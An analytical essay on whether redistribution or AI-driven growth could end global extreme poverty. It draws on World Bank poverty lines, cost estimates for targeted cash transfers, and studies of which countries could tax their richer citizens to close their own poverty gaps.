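# Advanced AI, Redistribution and Global Poverty

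## The claims and how poverty is measured

The World Bank, which keeps the main statistics on global poverty, defines extreme poverty as living below the international poverty line, now $3.00 per person per day. About one person in ten lives below that line. The share fell for most of the past 75 years, mainly because Asian countries grew richer, but it nearly stopped falling about a decade ago. Some people who build artificial intelligence now predict that it will make the economy so productive that nobody need be poor. Their critics reply that the world already has enough but distributes it poorly.

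### Three separate claims

People on both sides often slide between three claims:

1. Better sharing of existing resources could end extreme poverty without any further gain in productivity.
2. AI will greatly raise output.
3. The added output will reach poor people.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. An economist can expect AI to double world output and still doubt that a farmer in Mozambique will receive any of it. Anyone who predicts that AI will end poverty has to expect both the extra output and its delivery to poor people. The claim about sharing concerns what governments *could* do, while the two about AI concern what *will* happen, so proof that governments can afford to share would not show whether they will.

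In August 2025, Ben Spies-Butcher of Macquarie University in Sydney argued for redistribution in The Conversation's *If AI takes most of our jobs*. ScienceAlert republished the commentary, and the Indian news site Editorji ran a reworded version without his name, *The Role of AI in Promoting Equitable Wealth Distribution*. Spies-Butcher wrote that "we already know how to end poverty" and that the world already grows enough food. He cites Australia, which wastes about 7.6 million tonnes of food a year while one Australian in eight struggles to get enough to eat, mostly for lack of money. During the pandemic, the Australian government raised benefits and relaxed the conditions on them, and poverty fell even as the economy produced less. That is good evidence that a rich country with a working benefits system can cut poverty without growth. But he extends the point to the whole world without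 estimating what it would cost where half the population is poor.

Others have developed the global version. In 2026, the development economist Homi Kharas and colleagues proposed wealth transfers. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a study of household surveys from 34 countries, examines whether redistribution could end extreme poverty faster than growth.

The World Bank says on its *Poverty* page that economic growth is necessary but not sufficient for ending poverty. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) treats better-paid work as the main remedy. Adults in poor households are only six percentage points less likely than other adults to have jobs, but they earn far less. The report estimates that poverty would fall by nearly half if poor workers earned as much as comparable non-poor workers. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, raises a difficulty for both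 growth and transfers. Of the 43 countries not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption.

Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, predicted in an April 2026 post quoted by Transcend that AI and robotics would produce goods and services far in excess of the growth in the money supply. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded, stating that AI offers developing economies "a rare path to greater prosperity" if they adapt it to local languages, data and institutions. Spies-Butcher thinks material abundance is far from guaranteed. Global growth figures do not yet show such gains. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the Bank projected global growth of 2.5% for 2026, the weakest outside a recession in nearly 20 years.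 One year's forecast, however, is thin evidence about a technology's long-run effects.

Musk proposes sharing AI's output through "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". In *From innovation to inequality*, White (2025) counts AI leaders among the strongest advocates of a universal basic income, which is the same regular payment to everyone, with no test of need. White's main example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was involved in a trial that paid people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. Neither the US government cheques nor the trial is a plan to pay people in Nigeria.

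Past growth gives some reason for doubt. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, compares average consumption worldwide, which rose about 70% between 1990 and 2026, with average consumption among the extreme poor, which rose only 10%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because anyone whose consumption passes $3.00 a day leaves the group. The group's average can therefore never exceed $3.00, however much growth helps the poor, and the hundreds of millions who escaped poverty in China and India no longer count in it. Figures for whole regions are a fairer test. From 2000 to 2019, poorer households in Sub-Saharan Africa gained slowly, but faster in percentage terms than richer ones. From 2019 to 2025, the poorest there gained almost nothing.

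### Lines, gaps and targeting

Comparing people in different countries against a single poverty line requires converting currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) conversion accounts for lower prices in poorer countries. Suppose a basket of goods that costs $3.00 in the United States costs the equivalent of $1.20 in Malawi at the market exchange rate. A Malawian who spends $1.20 a day is then on a $3.00-a-day poverty line. The price difference affects every cost estimate, because a dollar that a donor exchanges at market rates buys more in Malawi than in the United States.

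Suppose seven people in a village of ten live above the poverty line of $3.00 a day and the other three live on $1.50, $2.00 and $2.50 a day. The poverty rate, the share of people below the line, is 30%. The poverty gap, the money needed to bring every poor person up to the line, is $1.50 plus $1.00 plus $0.50, or $3.00 a day.

The two measures can lead an official to spend the same money differently. An official with fifty cents and orders to cut the poverty rate should give it all to the person on $2.50. The rate then drops to 20%, and the two poorest people get nothing. The poverty gap falls by fifty cents whichever of the three receives the money, so an official trying to reduce the gap has no reason to skip the poorest. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves the stronger result that, when officials cannot see exactly how poor each household is, policies that minimise the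 gap give at least as much support to poorer households as to better-off ones.

In practice, no official sees it. Household surveys typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, or 500 to 5,000 people in a country of 50 million. So governments rely on targeting, which means choosing who receives a transfer, and how much, from what they can observe. A simple method is to pay every household in the poorest district. In a more elaborate method, the proxy means test, officials use a small survey to learn which visible traits, such as an earth floor or a thatched roof, go with low consumption, then check every household for those traits. The test might miss a widow who has no income but lives in a solid brick house. Because of such errors, ending poverty would cost much more than the world's poverty gap, which was about 0.08% of global GDP in 2023 at the older $2.15 line.

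### How many people, and where

Mahler and Bolch (2025), in *Behind the numbers*, explain that the global count comes from those household surveys, which the Bank converts at PPP and compares with the line. Where recent surveys are missing, it extrapolates from national economic growth. In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) put the number of extremely poor people at 824 million in 2024, or 10.1% of the world's population, and projected a rate of 9.8% for 2026. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* gives 811 million for 2026, and the United Nations' *No poverty* page gives 826 million for the same year. These differences are within the usual range of revisions. Between March and September 2026 the Bank cut its figure for 2024 by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation.

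By the United Nations' figures, 71% of the extreme poor live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Mahler lists eight countries where about half of the world's extreme poor live: India, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. Poverty has risen over the past decade in the last five countries listed, and only India has cut it substantially.

The long-run trend is much better. At the $2.15 line, the poverty rate fell from about 41% in 1981 to about 8% in 2024, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*. At the $3.00 line, the number of poor people fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. China accounts for about a billion of that decline and had almost no extreme poverty by 2015. India's decline began about a decade later than China's. Without those two countries, the world's progress looks modest. Most of the decline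 came from growth, which shows that growth can help the poor but not that transfers would have failed, since nobody tried them on that scale.

The 8% for 2024 and the 10.1% for 2024 describe the same world in the same year. What differs is the line. The Bank introduced it in 1990 at $1 a day and has raised it several times since, as the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) newsletter recounts. In June 2025 it moved from $2.15 in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices. Our World in Data, a research website, points out that both halves of the calculation changed at once. Better surveys found that people in many poor countries consumed more than earlier ones had recorded, which on its own would have lowered the count. But the line rose further than measured incomes did. The World Bank's before-and-after figures for 2022 are these:

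| 2022 estimate | Old line, $2.15 | New line, $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| World, poverty rate | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| World, number of people | 713 million | 838 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, poverty rate | 37.0% | 45.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, number of people | 448 million | 559 million |

Nearly nine in ten of the 125 million people whom the change added to the count live in Sub-Saharan Africa, though the change itself made nobody poorer. The higher line accounts for inflation and also represents a somewhat higher standard of living than the old one. A World Bank commission under the economist Tony Atkinson had recommended leaving the line alone until 2030, when governments had promised to have ended extreme poverty. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) criticises the Bank for having changed it twice since that recommendation.

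The promise will not be met by that deadline. If economies grow as they did over the past decade, the Bank expects both the rate and the number of poor people to be higher in 2030 than they are now, with 87% of the poor in Sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile and conflict-affected places, or both. The United Nations expects a rate of about 9%, slightly lower than today's. An earlier projection, reported by the sustainable development institute IISD, put 622 million people, or 7.3%, in extreme poverty in 2030, but it used the $2.15 line and is not comparable. The Bank and UN forecasts differ on whether the rate will rise or fall slightly, and none of the three projections is close to zero.

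The range of projections widens greatly after 2030. If countries stay on their current paths, Mahler projects a global extreme poverty rate of around 15% by 2050, or more than 600 million additional poor people. This is partly because populations are growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, against 0.5% elsewhere, so the global total can rise even while the rate falls in every country. If every country instead matched South Korea's historical pace, the global rate would fall to 1.2%, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*.

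### Why it matters where the wealth is created

Redistribution can be domestic or international. Domestic redistribution uses taxes and transfers within one country, such as Australia's pandemic payments to Australians. International redistribution moves money from richer countries, firms or people to poorer countries, as when a Norwegian grant pays for school meals in Malawi. Governments can compel domestic redistribution, but international redistribution depends almost entirely on donors' willingness to give.

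Suppose an American AI company earns an extra billion dollars. Some goes to its staff and shareholders, and some to the US government in tax. Congress can pass a law that sends part of the money to Ohio, but Nigeria's parliament has no such power over it, and few Nigerians own shares in the company. A Nigerian farmer may still gain through trade and technology, perhaps from richer customers abroad or a better weather forecast by text message, but no government can use taxes to guarantee those gains.

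Foreign aid for poverty reduction is small. The United Nations reports that donor governments gave $19.1 billion in grants for this purpose in 2024, down 8.7% from the year before. That was 0.02% of the donors' national income, a share that has not risen since 2015. Spread evenly over the world's 811 million extremely poor people, it would be about six cents each per day. The figure covers a narrow category that includes things like basic health, schooling, water and food aid, and donors give a good deal more under other headings.

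Poverty has been shifting towards the countries with the least to share. According to the World Bank, low-income countries' share of the world's extreme poor rose from 23% in 2013 to 44% in 2023, while their share of the world's population rose from about 8% to 9%. In 2013 most of the world's poor lived in lower-middle-income countries, where governments have more income to tax.

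## What ending extreme poverty would cost

Most of the cost of ending extreme poverty arises because officials don't know exactly how poor each household is. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, by Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus, Leo Selker and Stefan Wager, estimates how much this adds. The September 2026 version covers 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extreme poor. Its main figures use the older poverty line of $2.15 a day.

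Earlier researchers estimated the cost by calculating how much growth would bring poverty down to a given rate, then how much aid would produce that growth. The evidence that aid produces growth at any predictable rate was poor, and a World Bank team that used this method in 2002 called its work "a highly speculative exercise". Sahoo and colleagues instead assume only that a person who receives a dollar has one more dollar to spend.

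### Three households

Suppose three people live on $1.00, $1.80 and $3.00 a day. The first needs $1.15 more to reach the $2.15 poverty line, the second needs $0.35 more and the third needs nothing, so the total poverty gap is $1.50 a day.

If an official cannot tell the three households apart, the only way to be sure that the poorest reaches the line is to pay each of them $1.15. That costs $3.45, more than half of which does nothing to close the gap. A universal basic income set at the line costs $6.45, because it pays each household $2.15 regardless of what it already has.

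Some information about the households lowers the cost. If the third household has a brick house and a refrigerator, and a survey shows that almost nobody with both is poor, the official can leave it out and pay $1.15 to each of the other two, for a total of $2.30. That is still 80 cents more than the gap, because the official cannot tell the household on $1.00 from the one on $1.80.

### How the payments are set

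The calculation for each country starts from a national survey of what households consume and their other characteristics. The samples run from about 3,000 households in Uganda to 295,000 in Indonesia. From each survey the team kept only the 40 to 420 traits that an official could plausibly check, such as family size, schooling, roofing material, appliances, land and location. It dropped income because people can hide it, and ethnicity, religion and caste because paying people on that basis raises ethical and political problems.

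They then trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to estimate how consumption varies among households with the same traits. An ordinary proxy means test predicts only the average for such households, while these networks estimate how little the worst-off of them live on. For example, the networks estimate what the poorest 2% consume among families of six with an earth floor and no electricity in a particular district.

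That figure sets the payment. Let *c* be the poverty line, *x* a household's traits, and *q*(*x*) the consumption level that a chosen small share, λ, of households with those traits fall below. The payment is

*t*(*x*) = max(0, *c* − *q*(*x*)).

Say λ is 2%. If the poorest 2% of farming families with thatched roofs live on less than $0.95, every farming family with a thatched roof gets $1.20 per person. If the poorest 2% of teachers' families in the capital live on less than $2.60, no teacher's family there gets anything.

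This formula closes more of the gap than any other way of spending the same budget with the same information. An extra cent for every household in a group closes part of the gap only for households still below the line. If 10% of one group is still poor and 30% of another, the same money closes three times as much of the gap in the second group, so the official should move money there. The official should keep moving money until the same share is still poor in every group that receives any. That share is λ. Groups that receive nothing have a lower share still poor. An official with more money can choose a smaller λ and leave fewer people below the line.

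Sahoo and colleagues trained the networks on 60% of each survey and used the other 40% to count how many people would still be poor after the payments. They published their procedure in advance, which made it harder to adjust the method until it gave a favorable result. Malawi is the exception, because they had experimented on its data beforehand. If that had biased the results in favor of targeting, the benefits should be unusually large in Malawi, but they are among the smallest in the sample.

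### The price

The poverty rate across the 34 countries is 13%. Cutting it to 1% in each country would cost $211 billion a year. That is 4.0 times the poverty gap it would close, because much of the money would go to people who need less than they receive, or need nothing. It is 19% of the cost of a universal basic income set at the poverty line. The table compares other ways of paying. The figures marked "about" follow from the team's reported percentages.

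| Way of paying, 34 countries | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Exact payments, if officials knew every household's consumption | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary with household traits | $211 billion |
| One payment size, for eligible households only | about $293 billion (39% more) |
| Payments that vary only with region | about $306 billion (45% more) |
| The same top-up for everyone in a country | about $370 billion |
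| Universal basic income of $2.15 | about $1.1 trillion |
| Payments that vary with household traits, at the $3.00 line | $347 billion (64% more) |

A government with few trained staff might reasonably pay by region and accept the extra 45%, because this needs no household visits and gives families little chance to cheat. But the visits cost little compared with the payments. In Togo, a questionnaire for every household would cost about $16 million and save $272 million in transfers, compared with judging poverty from satellite images alone. Registration usually costs one to three dollars per household, and payment providers charge around 1% to 3% of the money they move.

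Making payments too small limits poverty reduction much more than making them too simple. Programmes in Mexico and Pakistan have paid roughly a fifth of what their poor recipients consume. In the three-household village, a fifth of the two poor households' average consumption is 28 cents, which would raise them to $1.28 and $2.08 and leave both extremely poor. Sahoo and colleagues find that payments of this size would not reduce the poverty rate very far across the 34 countries, whatever the budget.

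The value of targeting depends on the country. Where most people are poor, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo, identifying the poor adds little information, and in some of the poorest countries paying everyone costs little more than targeting. In countries where few people are poor, such as India, the main difficulty is finding them. Across countries, the cost of reducing the poverty rate to 1% ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 times the national poverty gap.

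The cost rises steeply as the poverty rate approaches zero, because the last poor households look just like households that are not poor. Reaching all of them would take something close to a universal basic income. So "ending" extreme poverty here means nearly ending it. A global rate of 1% would still leave about 80 million people below the extreme poverty line.

Ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost an estimated $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. This estimate uses the relationship between a country's poverty rate and its ratio of cost to poverty gap to project costs for countries without usable surveys. The relationship explains about two-thirds of the variation among the 34 countries, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises the estimate only to 0.29%. Household surveys tend to miss refugees and displaced people, but giving all of them a basic income at the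 poverty line would add at most 0.04% of GDP. The figures for some places, including Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, are projections because no reliable currency conversions were found for them.

No worldwide cost total exists for the $3.00 line. If the 64% increase held everywhere, the cost would be about $500 billion, just under 0.5% of world GDP. This figure is the fairer one to compare with the count of 811 million poor people, which also uses the $3.00 line.

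The share also depends on who pays. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) reports that Niehaus tells people who ask how much to give that 0.3% of their income would be enough, or $135 for an American earning $45,000. That holds if everyone in the world gives the same share. If only the OECD countries, most of which are rich, paid, the share would be 0.47%, or about $210 for the same American.

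### Why published poverty gaps differ

Sahoo and colleagues calculated the poverty gap of 0.08% of world GDP themselves, and other estimates are higher. Brookings' *A purpose-driven fund to end extreme poverty by 2030* puts the gap at about $100 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. Fabre (2024), in *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030*, estimated about 0.25% for 2022, three times Sahoo and colleagues' figure. Fabre also used World Bank surveys and the $2.15 line, and his estimate is higher even though his poverty rate for 2022 was 7.3%, below the Bank's own 9.0%.

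Part of the difference comes from currency conversion. At the Malawian prices in the earlier example, a donor can make up a shortfall of one PPP dollar a day with 40 US cents. Sahoo and colleagues count this as 40 cents, while Fabre, who left his survey data in PPP terms, counts it as a whole dollar.

Fabre also did not adjust the surveys to match national accounts, the official totals of what a country produces and spends. National accounts put household consumption 44% higher than surveys do, partly because rich households under-report in surveys. Fabre expresses his gap as a share of world GDP, but his description suggests that the world total also comes from surveys. If so, he is dividing by too small a number, and the gap looks larger as a share of GDP than it is. In his own check, closing the gap with a worldwide tax on incomes above $100 a day takes a rate of 1.2% on the raw data,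 but only 0.3% once he has matched incomes to national accounts.

The lower figure is the right one for budgeting, since donors pay in ordinary dollars. It still depends on the choice of exchange rate, because in some countries the official rate is far from the one at which people actually trade. Sahoo and colleagues use a World Bank series meant to reflect the rates people really get. At official rates, the programme would cost 3.14 times as much in Sudan and 1.66 times as much in Angola, but a quarter less in South Sudan.

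PPP conversion can misstate what very poor people need, because they spend mostly on food and it compares the prices of everything an average household buys. Fabre cites calculations by the economic historian Michalis Moatsos in which a subsistence diet costs $1.44 a day in Malawi and $4.10 in Kenya, both in 2011 PPP dollars. An income at the same poverty line therefore buys much less food in Kenya, and a poverty gap measured from that line understates what poor Kenyans need.

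The survey data are uneven. According to the Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty. The Question Is: By How Much?*, India's redesign of its household survey makes the size of the country's fall in poverty uncertain. Other sources show a smaller decline than the 90% the World Bank reports. Each percentage point of India's poverty rate is about 14 million people, so this uncertainty affects any world total. Sudan's survey dates from 2009, before its recent wars, and Timor-Leste's from 2007. From the same survey of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sahoo and colleagues calculate a poverty rate of 84% and the World Bank calculates 79%.

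### Whether sharing alone would be enough

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost about an eighth of what people spend on alcoholic drinks, even assuming no growth and holding everyone's other income fixed. This supports the claim that the world could end extreme poverty without becoming more productive, and it helps Spies-Butcher's case for global redistribution.

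But $304 billion would cover only one year. If payments raise a family's income from $1.50 to $2.15 per person a day, it will fall back when the payments stop, unless the family has used some of the money to earn more. To fund the payments permanently from investment returns, donors would need an endowment of about $7.6 trillion, or 7% of a year's world output, assuming a 4% return after inflation.

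Some poor households can earn far more on a sum of money than a fund manager can, so giving them larger amounts at the start might cost less in the long run. But families often move in and out of extreme poverty, and lump sums paid this year will miss the people who become poor next year. Economic growth would also reduce the cost. According to one estimate based on the World Poverty Clock, a separate set of poverty forecasts, the annual cost would fall from 0.27% of world GDP in 2023 to 0.23% by 2030. A government can therefore make this year's payments without higher productivity, but it may have to continue them indefinitely if productivity doesn't rise.

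The transfers also have to come on top of existing aid. If donors paid for them by closing food programmes, poor families would lose part of the consumption that the surveys recorded, and the calculation would no longer hold. OECD countries gave $223 billion in foreign aid in 2023, or 0.21% of world GDP, and have cut it sharply since. To pay for the whole scheme, they would have to raise aid to more than twice its 2023 level.

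Fabre notes that $2.15 a day barely covers a person's calories and is too little for a healthy diet or for necessities other than food. The economist Lant Pritchett accepts a poverty line this low as a milestone in development but objects to treating it as the goal. Sahoo and colleagues answer that their method works for any line, and they reran it at $3.00. They also compared their payments, which are designed to close the poverty gap, with a version designed to maximize welfare, which also counts gains above the line. Their payments did only 1% worse. That is a good answer to the worry that a poverty line makes officials neglect people just above it, but it does not answer Pritchett, who wants far higher living standards than any version of the scheme could provide at 0.28% of GDP.

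The estimate covers what is technically feasible and leaves out politics, as the paper notes. A parliament that insisted on paying something in every district would raise the cost. Most of the 34 governments would also need money from abroad. As evidence that voters might agree to provide it, the paper cites a poll that Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone ran in 18 countries in early 2026. In the nine OECD countries, 73.5% of respondents supported giving 0.5% of GDP in aid to the governments of poor countries. When asked to suppose that extreme poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 0.5% of their income, 59.5% said they would give their share. Respondents did not have to give any money, though, and the United States, one of the countries polled, has made some of the deepest cuts to aid.

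The effects on the wider economy are the hardest to judge. The payments would average 16% of a recipient country's GDP, compared with 7% for current aid, and in Burundi they would equal 89%. A donor who wants to pay Kenyans has to buy shillings with dollars, which raises the shilling's value. Kenyan exporters then earn fewer shillings for each dollar of sales, and the same transfer in shillings costs the donor more dollars.

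Sahoo and colleagues cite one estimate that when a central bank buys foreign currency worth 1% of GDP, its own currency falls by 1.4% to 1.7%. If that worked in reverse and in proportion, an inflow of 16% of GDP would raise the currency by more than a fifth. But the estimate is based on much smaller flows and may not hold at this scale, and families who spend the money on imported goods would offset some of the rise. The cost estimate also leaves out benefits. Trials in Kenya found that transfers made the local economy grow, so Sahoo and colleagues call their figure conservative. They warn against simply reducing the cost in line with that growth, since the gains may go disproportionately to people who were less poor to begin with.

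### A national trial

Trying the scheme in a whole country would be one way to settle the open questions. In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) propose asking a few very rich people for $1 billion a year for five years. A willing government would use the money, and perhaps some of its own, to run a national cash programme, which outside experts would judge against targets set at the start. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as a plan for wealth transfers, but the proposal leaves open whether people would receive a lump sum or regular payments, which is one of the things the trial is meant to test.

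Kharas and colleagues make a good case for the scale. Most evaluations of cash transfers have covered small programmes, and a pilot in a few districts cannot show how a large inflow of dollars affects a currency or how a national parliament reacts to the choice of recipients.

A billion dollars a year would not be enough to cut the poverty rate to 1% in most poor countries, however. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that it would be enough in Sierra Leone, which would need $0.75 billion, and just enough in Liberia, which would need $0.98 billion. Togo would need $1.5 billion, Malawi $4.3 billion and the Democratic Republic of Congo $31.6 billion. A small country would still make a useful test. In Liberia the payments would equal 24% of GDP, which ought to be enough to show any effect on the currency.

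The $5 billion for the trial could instead pay for vaccines or roads, so the trial has to do better than the next-best use of the money. Kharas and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling it "a no-lose proposal" because even if only a tenth of recipients escaped poverty for good, that would be 500,000 to 1 million people. The worldwide cost, which they call "a rounding error", is small relative to world GDP but not to any aid budget. Their August 2026 memo quotes a cost of $170 billion for 23 countries, taken from the December 2025 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*. The 34-country version replaced it three weeks after the memo appeared.

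The people behind the trial and the estimate overlap, and Blumenstock is an author of both. Michael Faye runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and could be a natural candidate to help run such a programme. Niehaus co-founded it. This is a reason for someone else to check the figures, which should be possible because the survey data are public or available on request.

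## What poor countries could raise at home

Ending extreme poverty would take about 0.28% of the world's income, but each government can tax only its own people and firms, and in countries like Malawi most people are poor. So economists also work out which governments could raise enough money to end extreme poverty at home.

### The antipoverty tax

The usual test starts with an income threshold. People below it pay nothing, and people above it all pay the same share of whatever they have beyond it. The economist then calculates what share would raise exactly enough to bring every poor person in the country up to the poverty line. Fabre calls this an antipoverty tax. If *y* is a person's income, *z* the poverty line and *r* the threshold, the tax rate is

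*τ* = Σ max(0, *z* − *y*) / Σ max(0, *y* − *r*),

where both sums run over everyone in the country. The top of the fraction is the national poverty gap, and the bottom is total income above the threshold.

Suppose the poverty line is $2.15 a day and only income above $6.85 a day is taxed. In a very poor country of 100 people, 40 live on $1.35, which is $0.80 short of the line, so the poverty gap is $32 a day. Another 50 live on $4 and neither pay nor receive anything. The last ten live on $10, so each has $3.15 of taxable income, or $31.50 between them. Closing the gap would take a tax rate of $32 divided by $31.50, about 102%, so even taking all the income above the threshold would not raise enough.

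Suppose a middle-income country also has 100 people. Five of them each fall $0.50 short, for a total gap of $2.50. Sixty have $8 each above the threshold, or $480 in all. A tax of about 0.5% on that $480 would close the gap, and each of the sixty would pay about four cents a day.

The middle-income country has a gap about 13 times smaller and about 15 times as much income to tax. These advantages multiply, so the tax rate it would need to close its gap is nearly 200 times lower.

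### Who could pay

Ravallion (2009), in *Do Poorer Countries Have Less Capacity for Redistribution?*, ran this test on household surveys from 90 developing countries, mostly from the early to mid-2000s. He set the poverty line at $1.25 a day, the official one at the time, and the threshold at $13 a day, the US poverty line for a family of four. He chose that threshold because he thought donors would be wrong to expect people who would count as poor in America to pay for their poorer neighbours.

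Most countries were near one extreme or the other, with a required tax rate below 20% in 45 countries and 100% or more in 29. Most countries where average consumption was below $2,000 a year needed a rate of 100% or more, while the 17 countries above $4,000 needed 0.8% on average. In rich countries, tax rates on an extra dollar of income rarely exceed 60%. Closing only half the gap still required a rate of 100% in 20 of the 48 countries below $2,000.

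Ravallion found no sign that a rich elite helps a poor country do better than others with the same average consumption. Higher inequality probably means more income at the top to tax, but also more poor people to support.

An error in Ravallion's table makes the required tax rates too low for seven countries, including Burundi, Madagascar, Mozambique and Tanzania. The table lists their poverty gap at the $13 threshold as 100%, which would mean that nobody there had any income. The formula then counts every dollar anyone has as taxable, so Burundi appears to need a rate of only 48%. Mongolia and the Kyrgyz Republic are also among the seven, with listed rates of 2% to 3%, so they probably don't belong among the few poor countries that Ravallion reports could close their gaps with light taxes.

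If governments taxed everyone above the poverty line instead of only people above $13 a day, the average tax rate across Ravallion's countries would fall from 42% to 18%. But on average 78% of the money would come from people living on between $1.25 and $13 a day. Bolch, Ceriani and López-Calva (2022), in *The Arithmetics and Politics of Domestic Resource Mobilization for Poverty Eradication*, compared the two approaches in 127 countries, using a poverty line of $2 a day. In 62 of them, no tax confined to people above $13 could close the poverty gap. In 27, even a tax on everyone above the poverty line could not close it, and 22 of those are in Sub-Saharan Africa.

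They also show that countries with similar poverty rates can differ greatly in their ability to pay. Just over half of the people in both Namibia and Senegal lived on less than $2 a day. In Namibia, a 55% tax on income above $13 a day would have closed the poverty gap. In Senegal, a 100% tax on such income would have closed less than a tenth of it, because so few people had much income above $13. A tax could do more in Namibia because more of its income is concentrated at the top, but by Bolch and colleagues' measure that concentration also gives the rich more political influence, which they could use to resist the tax.

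### Subsidies and armies

In *Gasoline, Guns, and Giveaways*, Hoy and Sumner (2016) repeated Ravallion's test with 2012 data, a poverty line of $1.90 a day and a threshold of $15 a day, again roughly the US poverty line. They counted a country as able to pay if the tax rate needed was 50% or less. About half of the world's extreme poverty was in such countries, much of it in India, where the rate was 39%. Nearly all countries with a national income above about $2,000 per person could end extreme poverty this way.

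They then added money that governments could redirect. One source was fossil-fuel subsidies, which mainly help the better off. In a sample of 20 developing countries, the richest fifth of households received 43% of the benefit and the poorest fifth 7%. The other was "surplus" military spending, meaning everything above the lowest military budget per person in the region. With both sources and a tax on incomes above $15, countries that could pay accounted for 75% of the world's extreme poverty.

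That figure is too optimistic as a guide to budgets. The International Monetary Fund's subsidy estimates are "post-tax", so they include fuel taxes that governments could charge but don't. Governments cannot simply move that money to cash transfers, because they have not collected it. Reaching the military figure would require India and Pakistan to cut their military spending per person to that of the lowest spender in their region. Hoy and Sumner describe both estimates as indicative and expect the military one to be contentious.

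The method is cautious in one way, since it does not count a country that could close 90% of its poverty gap. But even if partial progress counted, redirected spending would not help the poorest countries much. Subsidies and surplus military spending together would cover 5% of the poverty gap in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 8% in Malawi and Madagascar.

The 75% figure is also dated. India has cut extreme poverty substantially since 2012, and low-income countries' share of the world's extreme poor has nearly doubled. More governments can now afford to end extreme poverty at home, but a smaller share of the world's poor probably live in those countries.

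### How growth changes the arithmetic

In the earlier example of a very poor country of 100 people, if everyone's income rises by half, which takes about 14 years at 3% a year, the forty poorest live on just over $2.02 and the gap shrinks from $32 to $5. The ten richest live on $15, so taxable income rises from $31.50 to $81.50. The tax rate needed to close the gap falls from 102% to 6%.

Who receives the growth also matters. If only the ten richest gained, the rate would still fall to 39%, but the poor would depend entirely on the tax. If the gains went to shareholders abroad, the government could not tax them and the rate would stay at 102%. Poor countries face this risk if AI companies based elsewhere capture most of the wealth from AI.

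The table shows the rates that three studies calculated for six countries. Ravallion calculated the mid-2000s rates, Hoy and Sumner calculated those for 2012, and Fabre projected those for 2030, assuming growth of 3% a year from 2022. Each study used the extreme poverty line in use at the time and a threshold at about the US poverty line, so the columns are roughly comparable.

| Country | Mid-2000s | 2012 | 2030, projected |
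|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 100% or more | 19% | 0.3% |
| India | 100% or more | 39% | 1.6% |
| Ethiopia | 100% or more | 223% | 10% |
| Kenya | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 100% or more | 817% | 188% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | not covered | 8,785% | 744% |

In India in the mid-2000s, a 100% tax would have filled only a fifth of the poverty gap, but by 2012 a 39% tax would have filled all of it. The change was larger in China, where no tax rate could have closed the gap in 1981, but a rate of 37% would have been enough in 2005 and 2.3% in 2012.

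India's rate for 2030 falls with faster growth, but it is low even if growth is slow. Fabre's table gives 1.6% if the economy grows by 3% a year, 0.4% at its recent trend of 5.5%, and 0.1% at 7%. His text gives figures a hundred times higher, up to 156%, and treats India's ability to pay as depending on fast growth. Only the table's figures are consistent with his estimate that India's poverty gap is 0.1% of average income.

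Part of the improvement across these studies comes from the World Bank's switch to newer price comparisons, which changed measured incomes but not actual living standards. When Fabre reran Bolch and colleagues' calculation for the same survey years with the revised data, the number of countries that could not raise enough by taxing the rich fell from 62 to 52. He projects that it will fall to 34 by 2030 if growth averages 3%, so growth accounts for more of the total decline than the data revision does.

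The tax rate a country needs can also rise. Ravallion compared each country's earliest usable survey with its latest. In each round, 29 countries needed a rate of 100% or more. Eight countries joined this group between the two rounds and eight left it, though faulty entries in his table may explain some of the departures. Growth reliably lowers the rate a country needs, but many poor countries did not grow consistently.

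Growth and redistribution work best together. Fabre estimates that if every country had grown by 7% a year since 2016, about 1% of the world's people would still be extremely poor in 2030. A 10% tax on incomes above $6.85 a day would then have been enough to end extreme poverty in every country except Madagascar, which would have needed a 23% tax. But in the eight countries where average consumption was below $3 a day, growth from 2014 to 2019 was negative on average. The Democratic Republic of Congo is now poorer than China was in 1990, and Fabre calculates that even if it matched China's record, it could not end extreme poverty on its own before 2055.

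### The poorest countries in 2030

In most of his projections, Fabre taxes income above $6.85 a day, a threshold far below the US poverty line. Even so, a 100% tax would not raise enough in the five poorest countries. On average, low-income countries would need a rate of 70%, and Sub-Saharan African countries 49%. Nigeria would need a 20% rate, on top of existing taxes, paid by the 16% of Nigerians expected to have more than $6.85 a day.

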